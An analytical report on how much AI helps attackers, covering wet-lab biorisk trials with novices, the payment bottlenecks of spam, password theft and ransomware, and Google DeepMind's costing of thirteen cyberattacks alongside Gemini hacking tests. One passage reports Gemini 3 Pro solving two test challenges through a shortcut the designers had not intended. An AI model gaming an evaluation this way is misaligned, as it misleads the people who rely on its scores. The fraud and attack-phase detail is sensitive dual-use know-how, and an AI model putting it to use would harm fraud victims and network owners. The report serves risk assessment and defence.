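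Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also from SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people use “tacit knowledge” for skills of very different difficulty. A person can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, but needs years to learn how to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They warn biosecurity professionals against relying on the basic techniques as a barrier. This is a fair reading of the cell-growing result, but it doesn't undermine Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main claim about weapons programmes. The tacit knowledge she describes belongs to teams that work together for years, so a trial of solitary students on separate tasks can't test it.

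### Why a large gain on paper shrank at the bench

Raising the chance of success at any one stage by a given proportion raises the overall chance by the same proportion. So the common explanation, that better plans don't help because practical work is the bottleneck, holds only if better-scoring plans did not make the planning stage much more likely to succeed. There are two good reasons to think they didn't. A plan can score much higher and still contain a fatal error. The control group can also already get a usable procedure from videos and manuals, so the AI improves a stage that was stopping few people.

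The trials don't strictly contradict each other. A gain of 2.53 lies just inside the Active Site interval for a typical task, which ends at 2.62. The fourfold gain in accuracy on written problems lies well outside that interval, so most of that gain did not carry over to lab work.

The eight-week trial may also have been too short to show a difference in completion. The AI group got further through most procedures but did not finish more of them, and some of those people might have finished with another month. In Righetti's own model, most successes come from people who persist for a year or more. Nobody knows whether the AI group's early lead would grow or fade with more time, since the control group would also have had longer to catch up.

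The tasks may have been too hard, a problem called a floor effect. When hardly anyone in either group finishes, a test cannot show which group is better. Active Site notes that in its own trial, with about 76 people in each group and 6% finishing, one or two lucky participants can change the outcome of the comparison. The individual tasks with success rates nearer 50% are more informative, though they are weaker evidence about the whole chain.

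In an essay on the trial published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, Righetti points out that such a trial measures the model and the user's skill with it together, and that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the models could have examined photographs of an experiment. If participants who were slow to learn to use AI lowered the average, the trial underestimates what a more practised attacker could do. The evidence for this is limited. People who used the models more did not do clearly better at growing cells, but the estimate is very uncertain, and someone who is struggling probably asks more questions. Over the eight weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped, while those with it became less convinced of its value.

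Not all of the trial's simplifications make AI look weaker. The organisers supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did not have to hide their work or connect the tasks into a single project. Someone working without these simplifications would face more stages. AI might help a lot at some of them and not at all at others, but the trial does not show which.

### What the forecasters had expected

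The results surprised most people who had tried to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the Forecasting Research Institute in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, forecasting 30% and 40%. Superforecasters were closest, forecasting 8% and 16%, but they still expected AI to double the success rate.

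After learning the result, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Most had evidently not based their estimates on how students perform in a laboratory. When asked to imagine a later trial in which AI raised the finishing rate fivefold, they put the risk at 0.7%, roughly double their original estimate. The risk rose less than the finishing rate partly because their definition of an outbreak includes laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices using chatbots.

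They also expected that if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, about 7% of the AI group would finish, rising to 11% by 2030. Those forecasts look low if the SecureBio analysis is right about how many failures came from bad advice on points that newer models get right, since better advice on the DNA task alone might have doubled the number who succeeded at it.

### Models released in 2026

New models come out before a trial of this kind can finish. Four leading models were released during Active Site's trial, and participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. METR's essay puts the cost of that trial at 1.9 million dollars and proposes running one about twice a year to check the results of faster written tests. Righetti thinks the scarce resource is people who can organise such trials.

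Most published evidence on 2026 models still comes from written exercises rather than laboratory work. Anthropic ran two such trials of Mythos Preview, which it announced in April, one on writing a virology procedure and one on planning a catastrophic scenario. *Section 2*, an online summary of the results, reports that participants using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical failures in the virology procedure, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those using the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete procedure, and in the scenario trial no plan was both much improved by the AI and likely to succeed.

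A drop in average critical failures from 6.6 to 4.3 could mean a tenfold better chance of success, even though a small trial would still record no successes in either group. A single critical failure is enough to make a procedure fail. If failures occur independently, the chance of making none is about 0.14% at an average of 6.6 and 1.4% at an average of 4.3. The older model's better score than Opus 4.6 suggests that these averages are quite noisy.

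Anthropic's judgement became less reassuring later in the year. In June it wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but that it cannot replace rare expert talent, which the card calls "the limiting factor" in developing new ones. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reaches the same verdict on a model that differs only modestly. These are the company's overall judgements from many tests. A laboratory trial of novices using the same models would be a better check on the judgement about known weapons than the Active Site result.

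OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November, introduces 100 tasks in which an AI agent must interpret raw data from routine experiments, including failed and ambiguous ones. These tasks are closer to bench work than earlier tests, which mostly used tidy images that scientists had picked for publication. But the new test scores the model alone, so it doesn't measure how much of the model's ability a novice could use.

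### Trained users, the missing trial

All participants at Los Alamos and in the Active Site trial were beginners. As of spring 2026, nobody had published a laboratory trial that compared trained biologists with and without AI. Yet trained people account for about three quarters of today's risk in Righetti's model. Most of the experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* also worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices.

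Evidence from written tasks suggests that trained people benefit considerably from AI. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, biologists with doctorates gained more than three times as many accuracy points as students. In Anthropic's trials of Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet. According to Transformer, when Google and Anthropic had people try to get dangerous help from their models, the models sped up experts and confused novices, who received flattery and too little detail. Experts can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. Many participants in the Active Site trial could not, and some assembled the wrong pieces of DNA as a result.

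It is unknown how far this carries over to the bench. A trained biologist already succeeds at many of the steps that stop a student, so AI has less room to help. But the remaining problems may be the kind that take years to learn to solve, such as diagnosing an unfamiliar failure. METR's essay calls for pilot studies of experts to begin now. These will be harder to run than the student trial because experts are hard to recruit, success at new research is hard to define, and research that could also help an attacker needs closer supervision.

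## Spam and password theft: getting paid as the limiting step

An online criminal can succeed at every technical stage and still earn nothing, because junk email and stolen passwords still have to be turned into money. Three studies from 2011 and 2012, long before today's AI models, followed online criminal businesses as far as the payment. They concluded that criminals had plenty of what security companies were trying to block, but much more trouble collecting money.

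### Following a spam email to the bank

Around 2010, much junk email advertised drugs, fake luxury watches or pirated software. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) studied which of the services behind these sales would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010. Their software visited the shops as a customer's browser would and recorded who registered each shop's domain name and who hosted the site. By comparing the pages, they traced the shops to 45 sales programmes. A programme typically supplies the shop, the goods and the payment service, and pays spammers a commission for bringing in customers.

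A web page doesn't show which bank collects the money, so the team tried to place 120 orders, each with a separate prepaid Visa card. Of these, 76 were approved, and the company that issued the cards could see which bank had requested each payment. One order began with an email from a network of hijacked computers and led to a shop hosted in Brazil, a payment page in Turkey and a bank in Azerbaijan. The parcel arrived from India ten days later.

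| Resource | How concentrated it was | How easily sellers could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | One Russian registrar handled almost 40% of the advertised domains | Many cost under a dollar each |
| Web hosting | One Romanian company hosted just over 10% of the web servers | Thousands of hosting companies, some charging 30 dollars a month |
| Bank | Three banks handled over 95% of the goods advertised | Days or weeks of checks, and few banks willing |

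The 95% figure is weighted by spam volume. It also assumes that all the shops in a programme use the same bank. The test purchases supported this assumption, with two exceptions. The team found only one new bank in four more months of buying.

Levchenko and colleagues use "bottleneck" to mean the stage where criminals have the fewest alternatives, ideally one where switching is also expensive. A stage can be a bottleneck in this sense without being difficult or costly. Payments normally went through, and a payment company that served risky sellers might charge 10% of each drug sale or a little more, while spammers typically got 40%. Neither the probability formula nor the cost formula would have identified the banks as the bottleneck. The banks mattered because sellers would have had few alternatives if somebody closed their accounts.

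### Closing the accounts

Companies whose products the sellers copied soon began to do that. They bought from a shop and reported it to the card network, which told the seller's bank to act or face fines. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tracked the results in *Priceless*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers. Over two years they placed 429 successful orders with 25 pharmacy and 15 software programmes and obtained records of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the account in a complaint disappeared within 30 days.

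The table shows what the researchers' next purchases revealed after an account went out of use.

| What happened next | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Programme used another account at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Programme moved to a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

The last row barely differs, so complaints mostly drove sellers to other banks instead of out of business. But software sellers fared much worse than pharmacies. After a complaint, no later purchase succeeded for 6 of the 16 software accounts, against 4 of the 32 pharmacy accounts. One big software maker had targeted every programme and then each new account those programmes opened, so no bank had a reason to take such a client. In late November 2011, a programme called OEMPay told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was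 closing while it looked for another. A participant in a Russian-language forum reported that all the pirated-software programmes had closed. Complaints against pharmacies were less consistent, so those sellers usually still had another way to get paid.

Even a successful move to a new bank was expensive. Banks that serve risky sellers commonly hold back about 10% of revenue for three to six months, and a seller who lost an account could forfeit more than a million dollars. One spammer wrote that only about 10% of his orders were now going through, and another complained that Visa was "burning us with napalm". Some sellers tried to screen out test buyers by demanding identity documents, which also deterred real customers. Some of the researchers' purchases may therefore have failed because the seller had spotted them, not because it had lost its bank.

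Nicholas Weaver, who worked on *Click Trajectories*, describes a more complete success in *The Ransomware Problem Is a Bitcoin Problem* (2021), writing that the trade in Viagra spam effectively died in less than a year. McCoy and colleagues were still buying from many pharmacy programmes in mid-2012, but some had by then dropped brand names in favour of generic ones, so both accounts may be right. Park's (2016) dissertation, *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that action against payment accounts also limited services that knock websites offline for a fee.

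### More passwords than anyone could use

In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft argue that stolen bank passwords are not a more direct route to money than spam. American rules limit a bank customer's loss from an unauthorised online transfer to 50 dollars if the customer reports it promptly, and the bank must cover the rest. If a password were enough to send money irreversibly and untraceably, any dishonest customer could send their savings to a secret second account, report a theft and get the money back, and banks would go broke. Since banks willingly promise full refunds, they must have made such transfers very hard for dishonest customers, and therefore for thieves too.

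Thieves therefore need a mule, who receives the stolen money and forwards it by an irreversible method, often believing this is a real job. In one of the paper's examples, a thief moves 9,000 dollars from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps 900 as commission and forwards 8,100. When the victim notices, the bank takes the 9,000 back from the mule. The victim has lost nothing, and the thief's 8,100 dollars have come out of the mule's own money.

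This makes mules the likely bottleneck, in the throughput sense. Suppose a gang has 10,000 passwords and can recruit ten mules a month, each usable for one such transfer, so it makes $81,000 a month. Stealing another 10,000 passwords would give it a wider choice of accounts but add almost nothing to its income, and losing 9,000 of its original passwords would barely reduce that income. *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010) concludes that a small reduction in password theft would not reduce fraud at all.

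Both the number of stolen logins and their price suggest that mules were scarce. One network of infected computers was collecting about 300,000 bank logins a year, and most mules made only one transfer, so using every login would have taken about 300,000 mules. A Cisco report put the ratio of stolen logins to mule capacity as high as 10,000 to one. At that ratio, defenders would have had to prevent 99.99% of thefts before the gangs ran short of logins. The researchers also point out that sellers offered logins for 5% of the account balance or less, which makes sense only if emptying the account is the hard part.

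The price argument is shakier than they make it sound. They say themselves that nobody had seen one of these sales completed and that cheating was common, so some of the cheap logins were probably fake. The targets that thieves chose are better evidence. In 2007, 40% of phishing sites (fake pages that collect passwords) imitated PayPal, and fewer than 1% imitated any of the four largest American investment firms, which held far more money. One of the four, Fidelity, asked its customers for only a username and password, while PayPal offered an extra security code. But PayPal makes it easy to pay strangers and Fidelity does not. (PayPal's fame probably helped too, since a phisher who emails people at random wants a company that many of them use.)

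Florêncio and Herley limit their claims to the accounts of American consumers; small businesses did not have the same protection. They name the banks' own fraud checks as another possible bottleneck. Either way, the limit comes after the theft, and so after the last stage of the cyber kill chain, actions on objectives. Spies have what they want once they copy the files, but password thieves still have to turn the passwords into money. Someone who tested an AI model only on the kill chain's seven stages could find that it helps password thieves a lot and wrongly predict a large rise in bank fraud. The extra thefts would still hurt people, because victims lose time and confidence even when nobody empties their accounts.

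### Did cryptocurrency ease the payment step?

If collecting money was the limit, crime should have grown once criminals had a better way to collect it. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can charge for unlocking them, is the obvious test. Researchers described the idea around 1996, according to *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017), but the number of varieties rose sharply only after 2013. Before Bitcoin, gangs collected ransoms through prepaid vouchers (Huang, Aliapoulios and colleagues, *Tracking Ransomware End-to-end*, 2018). Vouchers were not available everywhere, and local law might force issuers to reverse or trace a payment. Bitcoin payments are irreversible, and victims can buy bitcoins in most places. Moneyness' *Why do ransomware gangs like bitcoin* (2021) argues that gangs like bitcoin more because nobody can block the payment than for any anonymity.

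Weaver makes the strongest case that the payment method was decisive. He argues that cryptocurrency was the only practical way for a pipeline company to send the nearly 5 million dollars it had just paid to a gang. In cash, the payment would weigh 50 kilograms. Even a corrupt bank would refuse the transfer for fear of losing access to the financial system, as the spammers' banks did. Sending it through money mules, at 9,000 dollars each, would take more than 550 of them.

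Extortion is also part of the explanation, however. A company that pays a ransom sends the money itself, so there is no unauthorised transfer for a bank to reverse, whatever the currency. Schneier and Weaver (2021), in *How to Cut Down on Ransomware Attacks Without Banning Bitcoin*, add that criminals had realised that data is worth most to its owner. MITRE's *Breaking the Ransomware Cycle* (2021) likewise lists both victims' stronger incentive to pay and attackers' lower costs and risks.

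The timing also suggests that cryptocurrency alone doesn't explain ransomware's growth. Some ransomware already accepted bitcoins in 2012 and 2013, when it demanded a few hundred dollars from individuals, and Weaver says it stayed small partly because Bitcoin was so inconvenient. Ransoms reached the millions after gangs turned to companies. When sellers of pirated software lost their card payments, some tried Bitcoin, but McCoy and colleagues report that it didn't work. Someone who wants cheap software can shop elsewhere, unlike a hospital with locked files. Cryptocurrency was probably necessary for the largest ransoms, but it eased the payment step only for criminals whose victims or customers were desperate.

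Gangs still had to turn bitcoins into ordinary money, a possible new bottleneck because much of it went through one exchange, BTC-e. Huang and colleagues traced 41% of the money leaving one ransomware family to BTC-e, and The Hacker News (2017) reported that Google researchers estimated the share at over 95% for ransomware in general. American authorities seized the exchange and Greek police arrested one of its founders in 2017, but ransomware kept growing. Huang and colleagues had tracked at least 16 million dollars in payments over two years, across several families. By 2021, according to Weaver, a single gang had taken 90 million in half a year. Cashing out had been as concentrated as the spammers' banking, but the gangs evidently found replacements for BTC-e.

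### When victims stop paying

Persuading victims to pay now seems harder than receiving the money. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) follows the CL0P gang through five campaigns in which it stole data from many organisations at once and threatened to publish it. Coveware, which helps victims respond to ransomware, estimates that close to 25% of victims paid in the first campaign, in 2021, and that the gang probably made tens of millions of dollars. Coveware thinks such campaigns have since become less effective.

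Total ransomware payments show the same trend. *Ransomware Payments Dropped Dramatically Last Year* (Scott, 2025) reported a sharp fall in 2024. For 2025, *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) cites figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Payments fell another 8%, to about $820 million, while the number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by about 50%, so income per claimed attack fell by almost 40%. Chainalysis estimates that about 28% of victims paid, a record low. Other estimates are much higher, such as the 54% worldwide that the security company Proofpoint reports. The exact share is therefore uncertain, even if it is clearly falling.

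### What AI adds to fraud

Most of the reported help from AI comes early in the chain. SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026), summarising Proofpoint's findings, says that criminals increasingly use AI to write more convincing phishing emails and research their targets, and much less within the ransomware itself. Some gangs now rely most on those same skills. In October, Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) warned senior partners at American law firms that several gangs were studying their online profiles, then emailing and phoning them. The gangs talk one person into a mistake rather than breaking through a firewall, and that person's laptop is "the entire attack chain".

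The value of AI help with the earlier steps depends on the type of limit that comes later. The password thieves were limited by capacity. Ten mules could move ten transfers, so a gang with twice as many passwords earned the same. A ransomware gang is limited instead by the probability that a victim pays. If 28 of every 100 victims pay, a gang that uses AI to break into 200 companies instead of 100 can expect 56 payments instead of 28. So AI that only improves phishing could have done little for the thieves of 2011 but could double the income of a ransomware gang today. If cryptocurrency did ease the payment step, it also made help with the earlier steps more valuable.

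The real gain seems to be smaller, since claimed attacks rose by half in 2025 while income fell. That may be because the extra victims were smaller or better prepared, or because gangs exaggerate. A gang's negotiators can also handle only so many victims at once, though AI could do some of their writing.

AI could also help with cashing out, mainly where the work consists of persuasion. Criminals recruited mules with stories about working from home, and a chatbot can tell such a story to thousands of people at once. It can't do the mule's job of appearing at a bank counter, showing identification and signing for a transfer. A convincing AI-generated voice or message might instead persuade account holders to send the money themselves. The thief would then need no password, and the bank would see a transfer that its own customer had approved. The money would still have to land in an account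 that nobody freezes, so the thief would still need mules or a cryptocurrency exchange. Banks can use AI too, including for the fraud checks that Florêncio and Herley thought might be the real bottleneck, since those checks largely involve spotting unusual patterns.

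## Google DeepMind's costing of thirteen cyberattacks

Unlike spammers and password thieves, spies and saboteurs don't need to collect money, so whatever limits them must lie in the attack itself. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind looked for that limit by estimating what each phase of thirteen famous attacks would cost to repeat. The project also produced a set of hacking tests, which Google later used on newer Gemini models.

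### From 12,000 misuse attempts to 50 tests

Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to fix a weakness in how companies test AI models for hacking ability. Defenders can't tell what to do from a model's high score on a difficult puzzle, because nobody has worked out which real attacks the skill would make cheaper. Just as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of ordinary goods, the team proposes a "basket of cyber goods", a set of typical attacks whose cost analysts would re-estimate as AI improves.

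The framework has four steps, and it begins by filling the basket. The team started from more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence staff had recorded in over 20 countries. Many of their examples are mundane, such as reading up on published software flaws or making a fraudulent email more persuasive. The team combined these with records of real breaches and chose attack types that are common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI. Because of that last criterion, the basket isn't a neutral sample of cybercrime. It holds seven types:

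- phishing
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which floods a website or network until it stops working
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which secretly intercept traffic between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips commands to a database through a website's input fields
- zero-day attacks, which use a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page that other people visit

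The team then did a bottleneck analysis, going through the files of Mandiant, Google's breach-investigation business, and listing the hurdles for each type of attack. A phisher has to learn about the target, make a malicious file or link, and get it to the victim. A zero-day attacker has to find a flaw, write a reliable exploit (the code that takes advantage of it), use it before the software's maker issues a fix, and keep it secret. Finding the flaw can take months of work, while keeping it secret takes little work but can go wrong at any time. The list doesn't show which one limits an attacker most, so the team also ran a survey to put numbers on the hurdles.

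The last two steps are to test AI models on the bottlenecks and use the results to score how much each model would reduce an attacker's costs. The team tested the models on 50 unpublished challenges from the security company Pattern Labs, so no model could have seen the answers in training.

### Ten experts price thirteen attacks

The survey covered attacks since 2010 that caused, or could have caused, catastrophic loss of life, serious economic damage or espionage on a national scale. Two hit infrastructure (Stuxnet and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid). Three were destructive or held data to ransom (WannaCry, NotPetya and the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service). Four were espionage (SolarWinds, Duqu 2.0, the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft, and the theft of records from the US Office of Personnel Management). The other four were data breaches at Target, Anthem, Equifax and Marriott.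 None was a denial-of-service attack, so the survey can't be used to check the hurdles the team had listed for that type.

Ten of Google's offensive security experts, who specialise in how attackers break in, each estimated the cost of two attacks, so seven attacks got two estimates and six got one. They imagined a Google security specialist of median skill repeating the attack without AI. For each of the seven phases of the cyber kill chain, they read a description of what the attackers had done, then estimated the days of work and any direct spending, such as on hardware. They gave ranges and rated their own confidence. They also estimated the least that a sophisticated attacker might need, so that the original attackers' mistakes would not inflate the figures. Where two experts had estimated the cost of the same attack, each saw the other's reasoning and could revise their estimate. Where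 only one had, a second expert commented anonymously.

The team converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000 a year, or roughly $2,000 per working day. It then worked out each phase's share of the attack's total cost and called any phase that made up at least 10% a bottleneck.

| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost | Attack becomes cheaper by a factor of, if the phase were free |
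|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 of 13 | 19.2% | $44,800 | 1.24 |
| Weaponization | 9 of 13 | 35.9% | $206,700 | 1.56 |
| Delivery | 4 of 13 | 8.3% | $15,800 | 1.09 |
| Exploitation | 4 of 13 | 9.8% | $19,300 | 1.11 |
| Installation | 2 of 13 | 3.2% | $8,300 | 1.03 |
| Command and control | 3 of 13 | 6.4% | $17,300 | 1.07 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 of 13 | 17.6% | $525,000 | 1.21 |
| Actions on objectives, without SolarWinds | | 11.0% | $16,500 | 1.12 |

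The last column comes from the cost formula, and the other columns come from Rodriguez and colleagues. Weaponization, which means building the attack tool, is the most common bottleneck and takes the largest share. Its average cost is equivalent to about 100 days of one expert's work, compared with about four days for installation. The bottlenecks were spread more evenly across the phases in the data breaches than in the other attacks.

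The 10% rule sets a low bar for calling a phase a bottleneck. The thirteen attacks have 34 bottlenecks, an average of 2.6 each. If an attack's cost were spread evenly across the seven phases, each would take 14% and all would count as bottlenecks. Eliminating the cost of a phase that barely qualifies would save an attacker only about a tenth of the total.

### Would costs collapse?

Rodriguez and colleagues warn that AI could make the hard stages of an attack much cheaper, which they call the cost collapse argument. But their own survey shows that a collapse in one stage might leave most of the cost of the whole attack in place. If an AI did all of the weaponization for free, an attack with the average split of costs across phases would still cost 64% as much as before, making it about 1.6 times cheaper. If reconnaissance were also free, the attack would be 2.2 times cheaper. To make it ten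 times cheaper, an AI would have to do all the work in the five most expensive phases.

The effects would be larger for some attacks than the averages suggest, though. The shares in the table must be averages over all thirteen attacks, because they add up to about 100% and several are below 10% even though the phase was sometimes a bottleneck. Weaponization took less than 10% of the cost in the four attacks where it was not a bottleneck, so it must have taken about half in the other nine. Getting it for free would have roughly halved the cost of a typical attack of those nine.

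The factor is higher still in dollars, if the dollar figures are also averages over all thirteen attacks. Without the last phase of SolarWinds, the seven phases together cost $329,000 on average, and weaponization accounts for 63% of that. Removing it would cut the total to $122,000, a factor of 2.7. This is higher than 1.6 because weaponization was a larger share of the cost in the expensive attacks in the sample.

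Costs could also fall sharply even if no single bottleneck disappeared. An AI that did nine tenths of the work in every phase would cut the cost of every attack to a tenth, whichever phase was the most expensive.

A modest saving can matter too, if it lets people carry out an attack they couldn't afford before. A group with $150,000 to spend can pay for a $122,000 attack but not for a $329,000 one. The number of such groups affects the number of attempts, which the survey didn't cover. Lack of skill can also rule out an attack. An exploit may be costed at 100 days of work, but a criminal who can't write one, and knows nobody who can, can't carry out the attack until a person or an AI supplies it.

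The survey prices each attack as a one-off, but attackers can often reuse what they build. Suppose a tool costs $200,000 to build and each target costs another $50,000. Free weaponization would then save 80% of the cost of one attack but only 29% of the cost of ten. For an attacker with many targets, AI help with work that has to be repeated each time, such as reconnaissance, is worth more than the survey's averages suggest. The framework does allow for this, as one of its proposed measures is how well an AI can repeat a task across many targets.

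### The SolarWinds outlier

In the SolarWinds operation, which came to light in 2020, spies hid a back door in an update to network software that thousands of organisations used. Actions on objectives cost $525,000 on average with SolarWinds in the sample and $16,500 without it. These averages imply that this phase of SolarWinds cost about $6.6 million, or 13 years of one expert's work, and made up about 97% of the cost of the whole attack. It was probably so expensive because the spies had a great many networks to work through once they were in.

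The usual advice about bottlenecks would be badly wrong for an attack like SolarWinds. Making weaponization free would have cut the spies' costs by at most 3%, while an AI that halved the work of searching victims' networks would have cut them nearly in half. Leaving SolarWinds out doesn't change the main result much. Weaponization's average share rises to about 39%, and removing it cuts costs by a factor of 1.63 instead of 1.56. But the outlier shows how much a sample of thirteen can depend on one attack, and on the one or two people who priced it.

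### What the price leaves out

The survey measures cost and can't show where attacks fail. Nearly every attack in it is famous because it worked, so the experts didn't estimate the cost of failed attempts. A phase can be cheap and still stop most attackers. Suppose weaponization uses half of an attack's budget and works nine times in ten, while delivery uses 5% and works one time in ten. If the attacker starts from scratch on each attempt, free weaponization halves the cost of each success. Making delivery certain to work cuts that cost tenfold, even though delivery wouldn't count as a bottleneck under the 10% rule.

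Hindsight probably lowered some of the estimates as well. The experts knew which flaw the attackers had used and which route had worked, while an attacker starting out has to find both and spends effort on dead ends. This would affect reconnaissance and the search for flaws more than the later phases, so the true share of the early phases may be higher than the survey found.

A median Google specialist is also an odd stand-in for a criminal gang or an intelligence service. The specialist's high salary hardly changes each step's share of the total cost, because it raises the cost of every day of work by the same proportion. (It would matter more if an attack needed a lot of hardware, which costs a poorly paid attacker as much as a rich one.) A different mix of skills could change the shares more. An intelligence service with a stock of finished tools would spend much less on weaponization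 than the survey assumes, and a gang might skip that step by buying a tool, or access to a network that somebody else has already broken into. The experts priced the route that the original attackers took, and alternative routes like these usually make a bottleneck less binding.

The survey is also small, with twenty estimates from ten colleagues at one company. Murray and colleagues found that security experts disagree far more about quantities than about probabilities, and these estimates are quantities, measured in days of work. Rodriguez and colleagues published the averages without the spread. The survey is good evidence that building the tool and studying the target usually take the most work in a large attack, but much weaker evidence for any particular percentage.

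### Gemini 2.0 Flash, early 2025

The team then gave the 50 challenges to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, running as an agent that could type commands. Each challenge hides a string of text, the "flag", which the model must find within 30 commands. Because the model does the work itself, the tests measure execution uplift. It solved both trivial challenges, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones, for a total of 11.

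| Skill | Success rate | Challenges solved, as the rates imply |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding detection ("operational security") | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Developing malware | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Gathering information | 11.11% | 1 of 9 |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

The paper gives the rates by skill only as percentages. The counts in the last column are inferred from those percentages and add up to 11 out of 50. The percentages are rough, since one more exploit would have doubled the lowest score.

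The model's strongest skills mostly apply to the less expensive phases of an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues connect its ability to avoid detection mainly with installation and with command and control, which together account for less than a tenth of the average attack's cost. Eliminating the cost of both would have made the attack about 1.1 times cheaper. Reconnaissance, the second most expensive phase, depends on information gathering, where the model scored 11%. Malware development is the exception, because the model did well at it and it is part of weaponization, one of the costliest phases. But building an attack tool often requires writing an exploit too, and the model nearly always failed at that, usually because it fell back on generic strategies.

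The team didn't conclude that the good score was unimportant. Three of the researchers, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, write in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (2025) that other tests often overlook evasion and persistence (staying hidden and keeping access), and that AI may be particularly effective there. They also thought that the models of the time were unlikely, on their own, to give attackers breakthrough capabilities. Evasion raises an attack's chance of success by helping the attacker avoid getting caught. Because hiding costs little, the survey can make it look trivial, so cost shares are the wrong guide to its value and the researchers are probably right about it.

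The paper does not complete the framework's last step. It has a heat map of where AI might reduce costs, but it does not score any model in dollars or days. For example, it does not estimate how much cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash would have made the Equifax breach. Many of the model's failures were simple, such as mistyped commands or repeated small variations on an idea that didn't work, and later models soon made fewer of them.

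### The same tests, later models

According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025), the Gemini 2.5 models solved six of the 12 hard challenges and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. It solved two of the 11 with a shortcut that the designers hadn't intended, but Google's experts judged that it could probably have solved them properly. By then, Google had dropped its other hacking tests because they added little to this set.

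The jump from one to 11 somewhat overstates the progress. Google now counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 10 to 200 attempts succeeds, and the newer agents could search the web and run their own programs. A model with a 5% chance per attempt has a 40% chance of solving a challenge in ten attempts and is almost certain to solve it in 200. Allowing many attempts is a reasonable way to test what a patient attacker could get out of a model, but it doesn't account for the cost of the extra attempts or the risk that failed ones might alert the defenders in a real network.

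Google and its outside developer had expected the tests to become too easy, so they built 13 harder ones covering all seven attack types. Each is a complete attack with several stages, such as studying the target, exploiting a flaw, mapping the network behind it and exploiting another flaw. In preliminary results, Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them.

Solving 11 of 12 single tasks is compatible with solving none of 13 chains, because a model must pass every stage of a chain in the same attempt. For example, a model with a 10% chance of passing each of four stages would almost certainly pass any one stage that Google tests separately, given 200 attempts. Its chance of passing all four in the same attempt is one in 10,000, so 200 attempts at the full chain would give it only a 2% chance of finishing. On 13 such chains, it would most likely solve none. A real attacker could do better by saving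 its progress after each stage, as long as nobody notices the intrusion.

Experts priced the phases, and Google separately estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate. Google explains in the report that it uses the costs and estimates together to interpret test scores and judge how well its safeguards work. This links scores to costs, which the 2025 paper did not do, although the report doesn't include the numbers. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at some well-defined jobs, such as basic reverse engineering (working out how a program functions by taking it apart), but still had trouble with hard ones. Google concluded that the model had passed Google's early-warning level for cyberattacks but not the critical level that the warning is meant to precede.

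Google DeepMind reached the same verdict on its next model in *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a February summary that reports better hacking skills but no counts. The model has a Deep Think mode, which uses much more computing on each problem. This mode did considerably worse than the ordinary model after accounting for the price of that computing, and it showed no higher ability even when cost was ignored. The cost formula leaves out the cost of running the AI. If an AI takes over a phase that used 20% of an attacker's budget and running it costs 15% of that budget, the attacker saves only 5% of the budget.

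Others had the same problem. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* quotes Slater, an executive whose company tests AI systems by attacking them, as saying public hacking benchmarks were "totally saturated" by the end of 2025. Slater wants new benchmarks to measure longer attacks and the effort or money they take, which is close to what Rodriguez and colleagues had proposed.

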